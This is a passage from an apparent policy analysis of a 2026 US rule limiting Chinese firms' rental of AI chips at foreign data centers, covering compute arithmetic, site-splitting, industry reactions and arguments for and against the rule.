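*Training.* The 10²⁶-FLOP run takes about 2.9 million chip-days at 40 percent utilization:

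2,900,000 chip-days ÷ 760 chips = about 3,800 days, or more than ten years

*Inference.* At 10 percent utilization, an H100 generates about 490 tokens per second with a model that has 100 billion active parameters:

760 × 490 ÷ 50 tokens per second for each copy = about 7,500 copies

With contexts of 50,000 tokens instead of 10,000, the chips would have enough memory for only about 4,500 copies. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips at one site to run a frontier model on thousands of tasks at once, but it can't train one there in a reasonable time. If Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's theoretical figure for Kimi K3 is right, the model's final training run would take more than two years at the limit.

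Smaller runs are still possible. DeepSeek-V3's main run would take about five months on 760 H800s. If training methods have continued to improve at the pace RAND estimated, training a model as good as V3 would now take about three weeks. Adapting an existing model is easier still, as the fine-tuning of DeepSeek V4-Flash on 128 Ascends showed.

The amount of inference a customer can do also depends on the chip, because TPP measures only arithmetic.

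| Chip | Most chips within the limit | Total memory size | Total memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 757 | 61 TB | 2,540 TB/s |
| H200 | 757 | 107 TB | 3,630 TB/s |
| Rubin | 85 | 24 TB | 1,630 TB/s |

For decode, a customer at the limit would do better with H200s than with the much newer Rubin. A Rubin rack has 72 chips and a total TPP of about 10 million, so a site could give its Chinese customers one rack but not two. Operators who want to serve Chinese customers without a license may prefer older chips. The H20 may not count toward the limit, since its performance is below the thresholds BIS set for controlled chips in 2023.

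### Splitting work among unlinked sites

An operator with several data centers might try to keep each one below the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises such companies to check whether BIS would count their sites together, and to consider serving Chinese customers separately from others.

Splitting inference across sites is technically simple because the copies of a model don't need to exchange data. Ten unlinked sites at the limit could run 75,000 copies of the model in the example. The sites would have to be separate, without a system that shifts users' requests between them, because balancing workloads is part of the definition of linked sites. Even then, splitting could replace only some of what Chinese companies rent. Providing one million H100-equivalents would take more than 1,300 sites at the limit.

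Training is harder to split. A customer would need about 39 sites to finish the 10²⁶-FLOP run in 100 days. It would need nearly 60 if the sites used a method like DiLoCo and lost as much efficiency as Epoch AI estimated for eight sites. The largest training run over the internet to date was much smaller, so nobody has shown that this would work at such a scale.

The sites would probably also count as linked, because they would be working on one model over a digital connection. The rule would be difficult to enforce against a customer that rents from many operators and connects the sites itself, because the license requirement depends on what the supplier knows and no single operator would see the whole run. BIS could require operators to share information about their customers, but the public summaries of the rule don't describe such a system.

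Reinforcement learning lies between the two. A customer could generate rollouts at many small sites and update the weights at a larger one in China. It is unclear whether sites that exchange only weights and text form a "unified whole". SemiAnalysis expects a broader version of this division, in which Chinese developers train models in China and run them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news site's summary of the article by Nanos and colleagues. That would fit the arithmetic above, but it would put training on the scarcest chips.

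### First effects

Within days, large Chinese companies warned that their plans could suffer. On November 18, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that reduced access to advanced chips could delay a future generation of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," Lau said. A day later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding data centers. Neither company had yet canceled a model.

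Lenders and suppliers reacted faster. Kok and colleagues report that bankers stopped work on a proposed $480 million loan for NVIDIA chips at a Malaysian data center that would serve ByteDance. NVIDIA reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. The rule allows some shipments already on their way on November 19 to arrive by December 21, so these companies seem to have been more cautious than the rule required.

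Nanos and colleagues wrote on December 4 that data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their NVIDIA chips. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This is an early figure from one research company, and some of the delayed projects may go ahead with other customers or after getting a license.

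Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax have the most to lose, because they would have to rent chips from Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, rivals that invested early in their own data centers and need the chips themselves. Benjamin Ho of Maybank, a Malaysian bank, expects Chinese companies to compete fiercely for chips at home, where SMIC's factories are already running at 98 percent of capacity and buyers like DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips.

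Governments in the region have responded cautiously. Singapore said it was studying the details of the rule. According to Garekar's *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026), the rule could end Southeast Asia's data center boom. On November 17, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

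### The case for the rule and the case against it

The main argument for the rule is consistency, since a ban on shipping chips to China has less effect if a Chinese company can use the same chips over a network. Avoiding the ban this way has become easier as cloud computing has grown. Rented chips were also likely to be the fastest-growing part of China's supply. If the Institute for Progress was right, the rule could prevent a larger increase in computing power in 2027 than Huawei's factories provided in 2026. The warnings from Tencent and Alibaba suggest that they have no easy substitute.

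How well the rule works depends on closing other routes to American chips. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, which makes little sense if the rule is meant to keep them from training on American chips. A Chinese company could also gain access through a customer that is nominally from another country. BIS requires suppliers and data centers to check who ultimately owns their customers, and it has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Checking ownership and use at hundreds of foreign sites will still take a lot of work.

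There is also a case for letting Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Chips in Malaysia remain outside China's control, and the United States can press the operator to cut off a customer, but it can do little about a chip already in Beijing. Renters also pay companies that buy American hardware. The argument would be stronger if operators had watched closely for dangerous uses. The old policy required no license for the service, so the government knew little about what customers did with the chips.

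The new country requirement also burdens customers with no connection to China. A Thai hospital that wants its own controlled chips now needs a US license, while the Thai subsidiary of an American company may not need one. Such differences could encourage governments to look for non-American suppliers, although Huawei can't currently supply many chips outside China.

Critics can also argue that the rule will speed up China's own chip industry. Analysts interviewed by Kok and colleagues expect Chinese companies to prioritize domestic chips, which were once a backup plan. Tan Kong Yam, an economist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, said China had learned that it can't depend on the goodwill of individual American executives. Tan was referring to NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for sales to China and resigned and returned in November.

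More orders and money will probably help Huawei and its competitors in the long run, especially if developers improve their software. But in the short run they are limited by supply rather than demand, because SMIC has almost no spare capacity and Huawei is short of memory. The rule also strengthens an existing policy, since Beijing was promoting domestic chips before November and had turned away H200s to do so. How much the rule speeds up improvements in Chinese chips will depend mostly on whether factories can get the equipment they need.

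The rule could make stealing models more or less attractive. If Chinese companies lost all their overseas chips, they would lose about 30 percent of their computing power. By the earlier formula, stolen models would then be worth more, before costs, only if the gap between Chinese and American models widened by more than 43 percent. But a thief might never have planned to run stolen weights in a foreign data center, where the operator or an American investigator could find them. That thief would have fewer usable chips only to the extent that other Chinese users moved their work onto chips in China, so a much smaller widening of the gap would make theft more attractive.
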